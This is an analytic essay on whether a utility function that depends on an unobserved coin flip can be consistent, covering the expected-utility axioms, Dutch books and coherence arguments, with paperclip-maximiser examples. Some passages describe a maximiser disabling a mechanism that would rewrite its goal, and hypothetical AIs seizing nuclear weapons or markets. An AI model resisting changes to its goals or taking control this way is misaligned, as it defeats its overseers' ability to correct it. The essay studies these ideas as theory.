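# Utility functions that depend on an unobserved coin flip, and whether a paperclip maximiser can coherently hold one

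## The coin example and the theory needed to judge it

A utility function assigns a number to each way things might turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. It is central to expected-utility theory, the orthodox account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. In most textbook examples, the numbers depend on things the agent will end up with and can inspect, such as money. But they can also depend on a fact the agent has never observed. For example, an agent could value paperclips if a certain coin landed heads and disvalue them if it landed tails, without knowing how the coin landed.

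The paperclip maximiser comes from a thought experiment in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It is a superintelligence, a machine far better than the best human minds in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. It converts the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The goal is deliberately trivial. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that nobody is likely to build such a machine, and that paperclips carry little of the emotional load that curing cancer or winning wars would. The example also illustrates the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an artificial agent's final goals and its level of intelligence are independent. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defended a narrower version, which holds that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. If he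 is right, a goal being odd is not enough reason to think that no capable agent could hold it.

### The thread

Stuart Armstrong also wrote the post under which the coin example appeared, "AI-created pseudo-deontology". He published it on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, on 12 February 2015, according to *Deontology*, an index of forum posts on GreaterWrong. It proposed a rough way to keep a badly specified goal from ending in disaster. One AI must maximise a utility function u that it does not yet know, and it may only design a second AI, which will act on a function v. Armstrong thought of v as u plus "nasty noise", a whole further function added permanently. The first AI has reason to design a successor that pursues its goal only up to a point, because an extreme successor might sacrifice something that turns out to belong to u.

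In the comments on *Stuart, have you looked at AIs that don't have utility functions?*, someone asked what it means to act without full confidence in one's own utility function. The answer was that an agent that wants either to maximise or to minimise the number of paperclips, and will soon find out which, wants control of the paperclip factories in either case. Someone then objected, asking why such an agent should care now about what will motivate it later. The coin example was the reply to this objection. The AI's utility function could be to maximise paperclips in worlds where a certain coin came up heads and to minimise them in all others, at a time when the AI has no information about the flip. The commenter who gave the example called this "a perfectly consistent and stable utility function".

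"Consistent" and "stable" are separate claims. An agent's preferences are consistent, in the technical sense used here, if they obey the axioms of expected-utility theory, the conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and later Leonard Savage, placed on rational preference. "Stable" concerns time. Earlier in the thread, a participant had described unstable agents as ones whose values drift in practice even though their designers define those values as constant. The comment gives no argument for either claim, and it raises three questions: whether the function satisfies the axioms, how an agent that holds it acts before and after learning the result of the flip, and whether that agent is a paperclip maximiser at all, given that in half the cases it wants the paperclips gone.

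### States, acts and outcomes

A world is a complete description of how things might be, past, present and future. It includes how the coin landed, so the result is settled in every world. An agent can be in a world where the coin landed tails without knowing it. Philosophers use the notion widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a possible world as "an abstract representation of how things are or could be".

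Agents usually group worlds into states instead of reasoning about whole worlds. A state is one way the facts outside the agent's control may be. The coin example needs only two states, heads and tails, and each covers a vast number of worlds that differ in other respects. An act is an option, described by the result it yields in each state. An outcome is whatever the theory assigns utility to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* illustrates these terms with a choice about taking an umbrella on a walk. The states are rain and no rain, and the acts are taking the umbrella and leaving it at home. If you take it, the outcome is the same in both states: you are dry but encumbered. If you leave it, you get wet when it rains and stay dry and unencumbered when it doesn't.

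An agent prefers option A to option B if it considers A more desirable or choiceworthy. The theory requires these preferences to cover every pair of options and contain no cycles. Some options are lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A lottery's description includes the probabilities, whereas an act is described only in terms of states, and the agent has to judge how likely each state is.

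Lotteries determine the exact sizes of utilities. Frank Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, proposed measuring how much an agent values a middling outcome by finding a gamble between a better and a worse outcome that the agent likes equally well. For example, a plain maximiser is an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips n, however the coin landed. It is indifferent between 75 paperclips for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of 100 and a 1/4 chance of none. If we set the utility of no paperclips to 0 and the utility of 100 to 1, then the utility of 75 must be 3/4.

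The zero point and unit of a utility function are a free choice, as with temperature scales. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each leaves the preferences unchanged. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the ranking, so the functions n and −n describe opposite preferences. The coin example combines both in a single function.

With utilities and probabilities in hand, the value of an act is a weighted average. For an act A that yields the outcome A(s) in state s,

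EU(A) = Σ P(s) · u(A(s)),

where P(s) is the probability of the state, u is the utility function and the sum runs over all states. The rule is to choose an act with the highest expected utility. In the umbrella case, let rain have probability 0.6, and let the utilities be 5 for dry but encumbered, 0 for wet and 10 for dry and unencumbered. Taking the umbrella then has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Change the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8 and the order of the outcomes stays as it was, but leaving the umbrella now comes to 4.4 against 4. A ranking of outcomes is not enough to settle a choice under uncertainty; the distances between them matter too.

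This form of the rule, which goes back to Savage, assumes that the act does not affect the probabilities of the states. This assumption suits a coin that has already landed and that the agent cannot touch.

### The function in numbers

Let n be the number of paperclips that exist in the end, anywhere from 0 to 100, and let p be the probability of heads. The coin is fair, so p is 1/2 unless stated otherwise. The coin-dependent function is

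U(heads, n) = n
U(tails, n) = −n.

An act that leads to h paperclips on heads and t on tails has expected utility p·h − (1 − p)·t. For the plain maximiser, its expected utility is p·h + (1 − p)·t. The difference in sign changes the ranking of acts considerably, as four acts show when p is 1/2.

| Act | Paperclips if heads | Paperclips if tails | Expected utility, coin-dependent function | Expected utility, plain maximiser |
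|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 100 regardless | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Make none regardless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make 100 only if heads | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Make 100 only if tails | 0 | 100 | −50 | 50 |

An agent with the coin-dependent function is indifferent between making 100 paperclips and making none, as long as it must do the same in both states. It still cares a great deal about matching the number of paperclips to the coin. The last two acts are at opposite ends of its scale, although the plain maximiser values them equally. To perform either of them, the agent needs a way to see the coin first or to wire the factory to it.

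The indifference also depends on p being exactly 1/2. One commenter in *Stuart, have you looked at AIs that don't have utility functions?* worked through a case in which the agent gives probability 0.51 to wanting paperclips and 0.49 to wanting them destroyed, and has only two buttons, one that makes a paperclip and one that destroys one. In the notation above, p is 0.51 and each press of the first button is worth 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. That is a fiftieth of what it is worth to a plain maximiser, but because the agent has only these two options, any positive value is enough to make it press the first button all day, as the plain maximiser would, rather than divide its presses 51 to 49.

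The function takes a coin result and a number of paperclips, n. No function of n alone could replace it, since 100 paperclips are worth 100 in one state and −100 in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an everyday example of this kind of dependence, in which someone choosing between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend likes lemonade better on hot days than on cold ones. The standard remedy is to include the weather in the outcome, so that "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather" have separate utilities. Including the coin result in the outcome does the same for paperclips, though the remedy causes a difficulty in Savage's theory, where the value of an outcome may not vary with the state.

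### A fixed function, a replaced function and an unknown function

Two other arrangements are easy to mistake for the coin-dependent function, because they can lead to the same number of paperclips.

Looking at the coin teaches the agent something about the world but nothing about its values, so its coin-dependent utility function doesn't change. If the agent sees tails, the probability p of heads drops from 1/2 to 0, and the expected utility of making 100 paperclips falls from 0 to −100. But U(heads, 100) is still 100 and U(tails, 100) is still −100.

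A different agent starts out as a plain maximiser but contains a mechanism that will overwrite its function with −n if the coin lands tails. After the flip, it behaves just like the agent with the coin-dependent function, making 100 paperclips on heads and none on tails. Before the flip, the two differ because the plain maximiser judges the mechanism by its current function. It expects an average of 50 paperclips if it leaves the mechanism alone and 100 if it disables it, so it will give up anything short of 50 paperclips to disable it. In the same paper, Bostrom made the general point that an agent judges its options by the goals it holds at the time, and that replacing a goal usually makes that goal less likely to be achieved. The agent with the coin-dependent function has no such mechanism to disable, because it already wants to make no paperclips if the coin lands tails.

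It can be hard in practice to tell one complicated goal from a succession of simple ones. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, discusses a character of Derek Parfit's who cares about pain normally, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. In Sharon Street's version she is Hortense, who books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic, knowing that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel. To Petersen this looks more like someone who changes her final goals twice a week than like someone with one "oddly disjunctive" goal, and Hortense's earlier and later selves do disagree about the same Tuesday. The coin-dependent function is disjunctive too, but its holder wants no paperclips if the coin landed tails, both before and after it sees the result.

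In the remaining arrangement, the agent is uncertain which utility function is correct, but none of the candidates depends on a coin flip. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a babysitting robot told to maximise the mother's utility function, which it does not know but may be able to learn. When she blocks the door and shouts that the children are not to go to the park, the robot revises its estimate of what she wants. Petersen describes a more general design that Bostrom took from earlier work. The AI weights each possible utility function by how likely it thinks that function is to be correct, then acts on the weighted average.

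The commenter who introduced the coin example in the thread conflated this with the fixed function, saying that the AI has a stable utility function and does not yet know what it is. That description fits the babysitting robot but not the coin example, because an agent with the coin-dependent function can know the function completely without knowing how the coin landed.

The difference shows up when an agent averages two candidate utility functions with equal weight, one on which more paperclips are better and one on which fewer are. If the candidates are n and −n, the average is 0 for every n, which matches the coin-dependent function at p = 1/2. But −10n describes the same preferences as −n on a different scale. Using it for the second candidate makes the average −4.5n, and the agent destroys paperclips. The preferences alone don't determine the scale. Another commenter had noticed that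 the usual methods handle this uncertainty if one treats utility functions as actual functions, and not as families whose members differ only in scale.

The coin-dependent function has no such gap. Replacing −n with −10n on tails would give a different agent, which would strictly prefer making no paperclips to making 100 however the coin landed, while the original agent is indifferent between the two. An unknown function can become a fixed one of this sort if some fact about the world determines which candidate is correct and the designer chooses a common scale for the candidates. The agent's function is then "n if the fact is one way, −n if it is the other", and the agent is uncertain about the fact instead of its values.

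## The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and the test of exploitation

There are two standard ways to test whether an agent's preferences are consistent. One is to compare them with a list of axioms. The other is to look for a series of trades that the agent would accept but that would leave it worse off by its own standards. The coin-dependent function passes both tests, as long as each outcome includes how the coin landed.

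### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley under the forum name EJT, lists four of them. Let X, Y and Z be any lotteries, and let qX + (1 − q)Z be the mixture that gives X with probability q and Z otherwise, where 0 < q < 1.

- Completeness: the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
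- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it strictly prefers X to Y, it strictly prefers qX + (1 − q)Z to qY + (1 − q)Z.
- Continuity: if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there is a mixture of X and Z that it strictly prefers to Y, and another mixture of X and Z to which it strictly prefers Y.

An agent strictly prefers X to Y if it likes X at least as much as Y but doesn't like Y at least as much as X. If it likes each at least as much as the other, it is indifferent.

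The theory relies heavily on independence. *On expected utility* (Carlsmith, 2022) illustrates this axiom with someone who prefers a world of puppies to a world of mud. This person should also prefer "puppies with probability q, otherwise flowers" to "mud with probability q, otherwise flowers". The flowers are equally likely either way, so they give no reason to choose one lottery over the other. Continuity, a more technical axiom, is violated by someone who values heaven infinitely, and cookies and mud only finitely. This person would prefer any chance of heaven, however small, to the certainty of cookies, even if the alternative to heaven is mud.

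Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. An agent that maximises the expectation of the coin-dependent function must therefore satisfy the axioms. Checking the axioms one by one shows exactly what this result depends on.

### Checking the function

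Let an outcome be a pair of a coin result and a number of paperclips. There are 202 such pairs, with utilities from −100 to 100. A lottery gives each pair a probability, and the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y exactly when the expected utility EU(X) is at least EU(Y). Three acts from the earlier table are our examples. X is "make 100 only if heads", with an expected utility of 50; Y is "make none regardless", with 0; and Z is "make 100 only if tails", with −50.

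Completeness holds because EU(X) and EU(Y) are ordinary numbers, and of any two numbers one is at least as large as the other. The agent is indifferent between making 100 paperclips and making none, which completeness allows. EJT gives a test that distinguishes indifference from a "preferential gap", which violates completeness. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album has a preferential gap if they still can't choose after somebody adds a dollar to the egg. An indifferent agent would take whichever option had been improved, however slightly. For the coin-dependent function, removing a single paperclip on tails improves "make 100 regardless". The option is then worth 0.5 · 100 − 0.5 · 99 = 0.5, and the agent strictly prefers it to making none.

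The agent's preferences are transitive because it ranks lotteries by expected utility, and if EU(X) ≥ EU(Y) and EU(Y) ≥ EU(Z), then EU(X) ≥ EU(Z). Each lottery has a single expected utility, calculated over both coin results, so the agent's preferences cannot form a cycle even though its utility function reverses its ranking of paperclips on tails.

For independence, we need the expected utility of a mixture. Mixing two lotteries averages the probabilities they give to each pair, so it averages their expected utilities too:

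EU(qX + (1 − q)Z) = q · EU(X) + (1 − q) · EU(Z).

The same formula applies to the mixture of Y and Z. Subtracting one from the other cancels the Z terms and leaves q · (EU(X) − EU(Y)). Since q is positive, this has the same sign as EU(X) − EU(Y), so the preference cannot flip. With q = 0.2, the mixture containing X has an expected utility of 0.2 · 50 + 0.8 · (−50) = −30, and the one containing Y has −40. The difference has shrunk from 50 to 10, but the mixture containing X is still preferred.

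For continuity, suppose that EU(X) > EU(Y) > EU(Z). As q rises from 0 to 1, the value of the mixture of X and Z rises steadily from EU(Z) to EU(X), and it equals EU(Y) when

q = (EU(Y) − EU(Z)) / (EU(X) − EU(Z)).

This value lies strictly between 0 and 1, so q can be above or below it. In the example it is 50/100 = 1/2. A mixture with q = 0.6 is worth 10, which is more than Y, and one with q = 0.4 is worth −10, which is less. The problem with heaven can't arise here, because no pair is worth more than 100 or less than −100.

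The only property of the function these steps use is that it assigns a finite number to each pair. The same proof would work for a function that valued paperclips only when their number was prime, so satisfying the axioms is no evidence that a goal is sensible.

The theorem also works in the other direction, from preferences to utilities. Carlsmith presents a version of the proof that measures every outcome by a gamble between the best one and the worst, as we did earlier for the plain maximiser's 75 paperclips. For this agent, the best outcome is (heads, 100), with utility 1, and the worst is (tails, 100), with utility 0. Fifty paperclips have utility 0.75 on heads and 0.25 on tails, and zero paperclips have utility 0.5 on either. Multiplying these utilities by 200 and subtracting 100 gives 50, −50 and 0, the values in the original function.

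However, no act can produce a lottery with a 3/4 chance of (heads, 100) and a 1/4 chance of (tails, 100), since the coin is fair. Carlsmith avoids this kind of difficulty by imagining that the choice takes place outside the world, with God offering to create one world or another. The agent can rank such lotteries even if it can't bring them about. The axioms also hold if we only allow lotteries that acts can produce. Each of these lotteries, and any mixture of them, gives heads a total probability of 1/2, so the four proofs still work. But we can no longer recover a unique function. Robert Nau's *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions chapter abstracts* describes a closely related set-up, in which the options are lotteries that vary with the state. Applying the axioms there yields a state-dependent utility function, but probabilities and utilities "are not uniquely separated" without a further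 axiom.

### Leaving the coin out

Now let an outcome be a number of paperclips and nothing else. Compare the acts "10 if heads, 0 if tails" and "0 if heads, 10 if tails". With a fair coin, each gives a 1/2 chance of 10 paperclips and a 1/2 chance of none, so they are the same lottery over paperclips. But their expected utilities are different:

The expected utility of "10 if heads, 0 if tails" is 0.5 · 10 − 0.5 · 0 = 5, and the expected utility of "0 if heads, 10 if tails" is 0.5 · 0 − 0.5 · 10 = −5.

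The agent strictly prefers making the paperclips on heads. If this were a preference between paperclip lotteries, the agent would strictly prefer a lottery to itself. That is a contradiction, because the lottery would have to be both at least as good as itself and not. No ranking of paperclip lotteries, and therefore no utility function of n alone, can describe this agent. The nearest candidate gives every number of paperclips the same utility. It correctly predicts that the agent doesn't care whether, however the coin lands, it makes 100 paperclips or none, but it wrongly predicts that the agent doesn't care which of the two acts it performs.

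The axioms presuppose that an agent treats two acts alike whenever they give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, and the problem here lies in that assumption rather than in any axiom. The assumption is reasonable if outcomes include everything the agent cares about. The number of paperclips leaves out how the coin landed, which this agent cares about a great deal.

The problem also arises with a biased coin. Suppose p is 0.6. "10 if heads, 0 if tails" gives a 0.6 chance of 10 paperclips and is worth 6. The agent could get the same chance by ignoring the coin, drawing a ball from an urn in which 60 per cent of the balls are red, and making 10 paperclips if it draws red. This is worth 0.6 · 6 − 0.4 · 6 = 1.2. The same paperclip lottery again has two different values. In general the difference is 20p(1 − p), which is zero only when p is 0 or 1. Once the agent is certain how the coin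 landed, it ranks paperclip lotteries either as the plain maximiser would or in the reverse order.

So whether this agent counts as consistent depends on what we take its preferences to be about. EJT makes the same point with an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. If its preferences are about flavours, it has paid to end up where it started, but if they are about sequences of trades, it may have got exactly what it wanted. Carlsmith warns against using this reasoning to excuse any behaviour, since someone who has just lost money trading fruit in a circle can claim to like it when fruit changes hands, whether or not they do. The coin-dependent function doesn't need such an excuse, because the coin was part of it from the start. This leaves open whether a theory of rational choice should allow the coin to be part of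 an outcome at all.

### A sure loss of paperclips

Even so, the agent will agree to trades that look disastrous. Suppose that 50 paperclips exist and a bookmaker offers to melt down 1 of them if the coin landed heads and 10 if it landed tails, keeping the wire. The bookmaker has to destroy the paperclips, since the function depends on how many exist and not on who owns them. If the agent declines, 50 paperclips remain either way, which is worth 0. If it accepts, 49 remain on heads and 40 on tails, which is worth

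0.5 · 49 − 0.5 · 40 = 4.5.

The agent accepts, although the deal destroys paperclips however the coin landed and the bookmaker is certain to make a profit.

This resembles a Dutch book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* defines as a set of bets that guarantees a net loss to one side. In the standard example, from a supplement in the same encyclopedia, someone has a degree of belief of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation. They will pay 51 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is false. Exactly one bet will pay out, so they spend $1.02 and get back $1.

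The loss of two cents shows that something is wrong because this person wants more money whether or not the statement is true. The coin-dependent agent doesn't want more paperclips if the coin landed tails. Measured in its own utility, the deal takes it from 50 to 49 on heads and from −50 to −40 on tails, so it risks losing 1 to gain 10 at even odds. Paperclips have exactly opposite values to the agent in the two states, so losing them in both states is a loss to the agent only on heads.

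The bookmaker also cannot lead the agent through a cycle of trades. Five such deals would leave 45 paperclips on heads and none on tails, worth 22.5 to the agent. To start again, the bookmaker would have to restore the melted paperclips. But reversing each deal is worth −4.5 to the agent, so it would refuse unless the bookmaker compensated it.

The test gives a different result with a good that the agent values equally in both states. Suppose the agent also cares about stamps and assigns each one a utility of 1 however the coin landed. A package that takes 1 stamp from the agent on heads and 10 on tails is worth 0.5 · (−1) + 0.5 · (−10) = −5.5, so the agent turns it down. With probability p of heads, a package that changes its number of stamps by a on heads and b on tails is worth p · a + (1 − p) · b. If a and b are both negative, this is negative whatever p is. Splitting the package into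 several smaller bets doesn't help the bookmaker, because the values of the bets add up. If the agent accepts only bets worth at least 0, their total is also worth at least 0, so the agent can't lose stamps in both states.

A bookmaker could still combine the two goods. The agent would give the bookmaker 4 stamps, however the coin landed, to melt 1 paperclip on heads and 10 on tails, because the whole arrangement is worth 4.5 − 4 = 0.5 to it. It would then be certain to lose both stamps and paperclips. But the bookmaker would be providing a service the agent values, since the agent would be 5 worse off on heads and 6 better off on tails, where it gives up 4 for something worth 10.

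Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, notes that state-dependent utility complicates Dutch book arguments in general. A trader's gains can show that an agent is incoherent only if we know what the goods are worth to the agent in each state. Nau (1995), in *Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities*, considers people whose bets reflect both their probabilities and how much they value extra money. He concludes that the decision that maximises utility is still the one that avoids arbitrage (a Dutch book).

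### Do agents that violate the axioms lose out?

The idea that inconsistent agents can be exploited has played a large part in discussions of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out at length in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He starts with the losses such agents can suffer and uses them to motivate the axioms. In his example, someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. They hold a slice of mushroom, pay a penny to swap it for pineapple, then accept free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, ending with the slice they started with and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because keeping the original slice does strictly better.

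For independence he adapts an experiment by Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with both probabilities halved. In his version, a coin flip decides whether someone gets to play, and a switch selects which option they play for. Before the flip, a person with these preferences pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the flip lets them play, they pay another penny to move it back to the certain $1 million. The coin-dependent agent wouldn't do this, because halving the chance of playing doesn't change which option it prefers.

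Yudkowsky concludes that if an agent doesn't visibly defeat itself in such ways, we can view it as maximising expected utility. He admits that his examples are not proofs, and refers readers to "professional-grade" results such as Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. He also says that coherence doesn't tell an agent what to value, so an agent can like pineapple on pizza without making the mistake of having circular preferences. On his account, an agent can also like paperclips on heads and dislike them on tails without making a mistake.

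EJT objects that no theorem supports the general claim that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the axioms with a utility function but doesn't involve exploitation. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. John Wentworth, reviewing the LessWrong copy of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, had complained that most critics knew only the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and overlooked stronger ones, including Wald's. EJT answers that Wald's theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that agents without them will lose anything.

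EJT also describes an agent that violates completeness but avoids exploitation. Take someone with a preferential gap between the wedding album and the egg, whether or not the egg comes with a dollar. They could trade the egg and dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. They can avoid this by never choosing anything strictly worse than an option they already turned down. Under this policy, once they have traded away the egg and dollar, they keep the album. This doesn't go against their preferences, because they had no preference between the album and the egg. EJT shows that the policy protects such an agent from every trap of this kind, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices.

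Some commenters thought EJT had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Another argued that an agent that sticks to its past choices will look from the outside as if it had complete preferences. EJT replied that once we have settled what the preferences are about, we can observe gaps in them from the outside. His counterexample seems to me to survive these objections, at least as a reply to the claim that every violator is exploitable in principle.

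This dispute doesn't affect the coin-dependent function, because Yudkowsky and EJT disagree about agents that violate the axioms, and this agent satisfies them. We can also show directly that the agent never chooses a dominated strategy. If an alternative gave it at least as much utility in both states and more in one, that alternative would have higher expected utility, provided the agent gives both heads and tails a positive probability. The agent would therefore have chosen the alternative. This argument uses only arithmetic and the fact that the agent maximises expected utility, so it holds whoever is right about agents that violate the axioms. EJT's argument does make the result less distinctive, since an agent with preferential gaps and the right policy can be equally safe from exploitation.

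## Which conditions a utility function may contain

The coin-dependent utility function satisfies the axioms because each outcome includes how the coin landed. If outcomes omit the coin, the same agent's preferences are inconsistent. The agent may therefore seem to satisfy the axioms only because we chose a convenient description of the outcomes. One could object that if outcomes may include anything, every agent can satisfy the axioms, so requiring consistency rules out no agent.

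### How redescription can empty the axioms

John Broome raised this worry with the case of Maurice, a traveller, which Filipović (2024) retells in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could have gone climbing would be cowardly. His explanation makes sense, but his preferences form a cycle, which transitivity forbids. The usual remedy is to split staying at home into two outcomes. Maurice ranks staying at home without cowardice above Rome, and staying at home as a coward below mountaineering, so there is no cycle.

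But anyone with a cycle of preferences can use this remedy. Herb, an investor in Filipović's article, wants only a high return on his shares. Yet he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, simply because he hates certain shares when certain others are on offer. He too can split an outcome, putting "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" at the top of his ranking and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" at the bottom.

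Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, applied the idea to whole histories of the world. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs his argument with a creature that just twitches on the ground. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the creature's next action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if a is what the creature in fact does after h, and 0 otherwise.

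The creature gets the highest possible score at every moment, so it maximises this function. The same construction works for any other behaviour. Shah concludes that we can't predict anything about what an agent will do just from knowing that it maximises expected utility. In particular, we can't infer that an advanced AI will pursue goals in the way that people find dangerous.

The twitching creature and the coin-dependent agent both rely on utility functions being allowed to depend on anything in the description of a world, which includes the creature's twitches as well as the coin. We could exclude the twitches by giving utilities only to snapshots of the world at a single moment. But if somebody melted the coin down years ago, a snapshot of the finished paperclips may contain no trace of how it landed, so this restriction would also exclude the coin-dependent function. It would also exclude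 the preferences of someone who wants to repay a loan because a friend once made it.

Grace accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but denies that this makes coherence empty. A function may fit a creature's behaviour without the creature having that function. On her view, coherence constrains an agent's actual preferences and beliefs together with its behaviour. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the car, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The two cars look the same from outside, but only the quarrelling couple has a conflict to resolve, and they will probably drive off once they resolve it.

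She also describes an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for something no better than what it had for $5. The assistant has made no mistake if it just likes agreeing to things, but if it wants its owner to have a good membership and keep their money, it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards and has a reason to change.

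This answers the charge of emptiness, but it means we can't always tell from an agent's behaviour whether it is coherent. Suppose a plain maximiser foolishly accepts the bookmaker's deal from the previous section, which melts 1 paperclip on heads and 10 on tails, and then claims to have had the coin-dependent function all along. We could test this by offering it a free extra paperclip if the coin landed tails. The offer is worth 0.5 to a plain maximiser and −0.5 to an agent with the coin-dependent function. But an agent determined to defend its claim could turn the offer down and add a clause to its supposed function for every test we devise. If Grace is right, there is still a fact about what it wanted when it took the deal.

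Grace argues that coherence can tell us about real agents without ruling out any behaviour, because it can make some behaviours more likely than others. Incoherent agents waste resources, so they and their designers have an incentive to remove the incoherence, and coherent agents have an advantage when competing with incoherent ones. She expects the resulting agents to resemble the originals with fewer internal conflicts, and few of them to end up wanting an exact series of twitches. A related argument is that if an AI is trained by grading its results, the training will penalise strategies that go round in circles. Both arguments depend on how agents come about, which the axioms don't describe. Grace admits that she doesn't know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and that humans have stayed incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years.

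Consistency also rules out many behaviours once we specify what an agent cares about. Let an outcome contain everything about a world that matters to the agent, and nothing else. For the coin-dependent agent, an outcome is the coin result and the number of paperclips. It doesn't care what day a paperclip was made or how the atoms in the sun are arranged. If it paid to exchange ten Monday paperclips for ten Tuesday ones, and then paid to exchange them back, it would be inconsistent, because neither exchange changes the coin result or the number of paperclips.

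### Features of the world and the identity of the agent

A narrower rule would let an agent care about any feature of the world except which agent it is. The argument for this rule uses an example in which Alice and Carol each have an AI, and both AIs have the same beliefs and preferences. Each AI's first priority is that the Earth isn't destroyed. After that, it wants as many paperclips as possible if it could blow up the Earth within the next month, and as many staples as possible if it couldn't. Carol's AI wants paperclips because it has seized the world's nuclear weapons, while Alice's has taken over the stock markets and wants staples. If an accident later destroyed one of them, the survivor would fill the world with the object it wanted, unless the two had made a deal.

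The AIs share a formula but steer the world in different directions. According to the argument, this is because the formula alone doesn't specify a direction. It is a function that returns one once we specify which agent is running it. In this case it amounts to "if thisAgent is Alice's AI, maximise paperclips; if it is Carol's, maximise staples", with the goods swapped to match who holds the weapons, where "thisAgent" refers to whichever agent is running the code.

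"The coin landed heads" passes this test. Whether it is true in a given world doesn't depend on which agent evaluates it, so the coin-dependent function gives each world a single number. Two copies of the agent may want different things if one has seen the coin and the other hasn't, but their disagreement is about a fact and ends when they share what they know. Alice's and Carol's AIs, by contrast, agree on all the facts and still want different things.

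But suppose each copy carries its own coin and both use the function "n if my coin landed heads, −n if it landed tails". If one coin shows heads and the other tails, one copy will want more paperclips and the other fewer, so they will work against each other. To share a goal, they need a function that specifies one particular coin, for example by where and when somebody flipped it.

One critic of this proposal questioned whether the AIs were steering in different directions. The defender of the rule answered that two agents with a common direction should get the same payoff from any combination of their actions. The critic replied that this depends on what "same" means, because two AIs that run identical algorithms, each trying to monopolise the planet's resources, are in a zero-sum contest but are also, in a reasonable sense, heading the same way. The defender conceded that the best meaning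 of "same direction" is a question of definition.

The critic added that if the word "thisAgent" makes the AIs' goals different, then they never had the same preferences. Replacing it with "an agent running this algorithm" would make the two AIs behave as one. The defender accepted this, because the rule requires preferences to be rewritten in such terms. Rewriting them can take some thought. Suppose Alice, a manager, decides not to recommend her employee Bob for a project he would love, because she needs him on her own team, and then wants to give him a larger bonus to make up for it. The critic suggested that Alice may simply have learned that Bob is more valuable than she thought. But if she cares about the missed opportunity itself, and her AI is to act on this preference, she has to decide whether it concerns what she, the company or the AI could have done, because each choice gives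 a different utility function.

This rule requires more than the axioms do. Alice's AI, considered alone, can have consistent preferences about staples. So can a selfish person who wants the last sandwich, even though a second person with the same desire would be a rival. The rule is a test of whether several agents have a common goal, and it seems too strong as a condition on each agent's rationality.

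*Two agents can have the same source code* (Skalse, 2018) gives a simpler case of the same conflict. Two copies of a program that aims to gain resources share an environment, and each copy pushes the world towards states in which it has the resources itself. If a utility function maps states of the world to numbers, the copies are optimising different utility functions, although their code is identical.

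Robert Miles, replying to Skalse, traced the difference to words like "me" and "I" in the code. Until we specify the agent, these words don't refer to anything, so the code doesn't assign numbers to states of the world. Another commenter, Vaniver, compared the copies to clones who each want dollars in their own wallet. He doubted that such conflicts could arise without a term that refers to something different for each copy. Chris van Merwijk thought they could arise without explicit self-reference, because two identical worms in different places would also push the world towards different states.

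A commenter called cousin_it argued that very smart agents would avoid the conflict. Before observing anything, each copy would replace its selfish function with a sum of all the copies' functions, each weighted by the agent's prior probability of being that copy. If Alice's and Carol's AIs did this before either had seized anything, and each had even odds of ending up with the weapons, both would value a paperclip at 1/2 and a staple at 1/2.

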